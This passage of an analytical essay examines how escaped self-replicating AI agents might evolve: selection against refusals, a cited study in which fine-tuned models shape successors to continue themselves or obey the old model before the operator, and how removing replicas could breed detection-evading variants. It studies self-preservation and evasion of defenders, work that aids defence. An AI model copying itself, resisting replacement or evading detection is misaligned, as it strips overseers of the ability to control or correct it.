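Finally, the calculation counts opportunities rather than time. A refusal may take a minute, while a full attempt takes about 45 minutes. If the harness resent the request after each refusal, and each new request had the same chance of success, the original would need about 1.6 extra requests per attempt. That would slow it down by less than 4%, and the variant's advantage over five generations would shrink from a factor of 128 to about 1.2. Selection against refusal would be strong only if a refusal ended the replica's chance, for example because the harness stopped or the machine became unavailable.

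A person who released a replicator could remove its refusals beforehand, so there might be none left to select against. The example matters more for a population whose founders still sometimes refuse.

### Models that shape their successors

Boudry and Friederich suggest that highly intelligent AI systems that escaped human control would plan their own evolution rather than leave it to blind selection. For instance, a model that trains its own successor might try to make the successor resemble itself, which would counteract drift.

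Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested something close to this. They fine-tuned five open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B, on 1,200 short questions and answers about what "I" refers to. Each model had five versions, each taught that it was a different thing: its weights, the running process, the model family, its goal or its preferences. The training text expressed no wishes or values. They then gave each version written scenarios and asked it to pick an option.

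Some of the scenarios concerned copying. When asked to approve an extra copy of themselves that would bring no practical benefit, the models without the fine-tuning agreed 15% of the time on average. The versions that identified with something copyable (weights, family, goal or preferences) agreed 42% to 53% of the time. Approval rose in four of the five models but fell in Gemma, from 69% to between 3% and 12%. A small amount of fine-tuning on an apparently unrelated subject can therefore change a model's stated willingness to be copied, in either direction. Such fine-tuning is a possible source of the heritable variation that the refusal example needs.

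In three further scenarios, the model shaped a successor. In the first, the model was about to be retired, though a backup would remain. It could train the successor to see itself as the model's continuation, or as a separate individual that obeyed either the model before the operator or simply the operator. In the second, the model was preparing training examples that described six views of identity, and it could represent all six equally or give one of them half of the set. In the third, there was no backup. The model chose whether the successor would keep the attribute the model identified with, such as its goal, and whether the successor would learn to identify with that attribute too.

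| What the model learned it was | Continuation | Obeys old model first | Obeys operator | Favoured its own view of identity | Kept its own attribute (and taught the successor to identify with it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4% | 0% | 96% | – | 98% (79%) |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% | 77% | 92% (42%) |
| Model family | 48% | 8% | 43% | 88% | 94% (83%) |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% | 77% | 98% (67%) |
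| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% | 67% | 96% (59%) |
| Running process | 10% | 4% | 86% | 69% | 84% (58%) |

The untrained models answered the last question about their preferences. The options in that scenario only roughly fit the weights and running-process versions, because a successor cannot really be the same process.

Hao and Ho conclude that a model that can regard its successor as another self uses its influence to reproduce itself. In the third scenario, few versions gave the successor a different attribute and taught it to identify with that attribute. Hao and Ho argue that many would have chosen this option if the models' only goal had been to spread their view of identity.

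The results support a weaker conclusion, because most of the effect seems to be a general preference for leaving things as they are. When Hao and Ho asked three of the five models to configure the successor of an unrelated system, the versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences kept that system's attribute 87% of the time on average, compared with 95% for their own successor. The paper also describes choosing a continuation as going against the operator's instruction, but the scenario contains no such instruction. It says only that the operator asked for a successor and that the model is deciding how to configure it.

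In all of these results, the models chose between written options, and each version came from one training run. No model trained anything, and Hao and Ho say they measured stated preferences rather than attempted actions.

Even a model that tried to preserve itself in this way would do so imperfectly. Suppose that each generation favours its own view of identity 88% of the time, the highest rate in the table, and that its successor always adopts the view it favours. The chance that five generations in a row favour their own view is then 53%. If the rate is 67%, the chance falls to 14%. A replicator could resist drift much more easily by keeping the original weight file and comparing each new version with it, or by not changing the weights at all.

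Passing a trait on faithfully would not protect it from selection. In the Price equation, the transmission term is zero when offspring match their parents exactly, but the selection term remains. If a line of replicators preserved a habit that halved its number of copies, it would shrink relative to lines that had dropped the habit.

### Whether removal breeds evasion

People who remove replicas might select for ones that are hard to find, just as antibiotics often leave behind the bacteria that are hardest to kill. This is an inference, since nobody removed replicas while they were spreading in the Palisade, Toronto or Anthropic tests.

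Suppose a replica would make 3 copies if left alone, and defenders remove 90% of ordinary replicas before they copy themselves but only 50% of a rare variant. The ordinary replicas then have an R of 0.3 and the variant has an R of 1.5. In a population of 10,000 that includes ten variants, about 24 ordinary replicas and 76 variants would remain after five generations. The defenders would have reduced the population by 99%, but it would be about to grow again.

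If one replica in a thousand can escape a method of detection, a population of a hundred has about a 90% chance of containing none that can, so removing replicas early makes it less likely that any will survive. Combining unrelated methods of detection also helps, just as doctors use several drugs at once because a bacterium that resists one is unlikely to resist the others. If one replica in a thousand could escape each of two such methods, only one in a million would escape both, and a population of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of containing one.

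As with refusals, selection for evasion needs heritable differences. Exact copies with identical files have none, and one good detection method could find nearly all of them. In the Palisade tests, however, agents set up each replica differently, and some of those differences could pass to the next copy.

Unlike bacteria, which have to wait for a lucky mutation, an agent that can work out why other replicas disappeared could change its own behaviour and pass the change on in its notes. But a replica that defenders remove without warning leaves no notes about what went wrong, so the agent would have to learn from copies that survived or from what defenders publish. Defenders can study the replicas they catch and change their own methods without waiting for a new generation.
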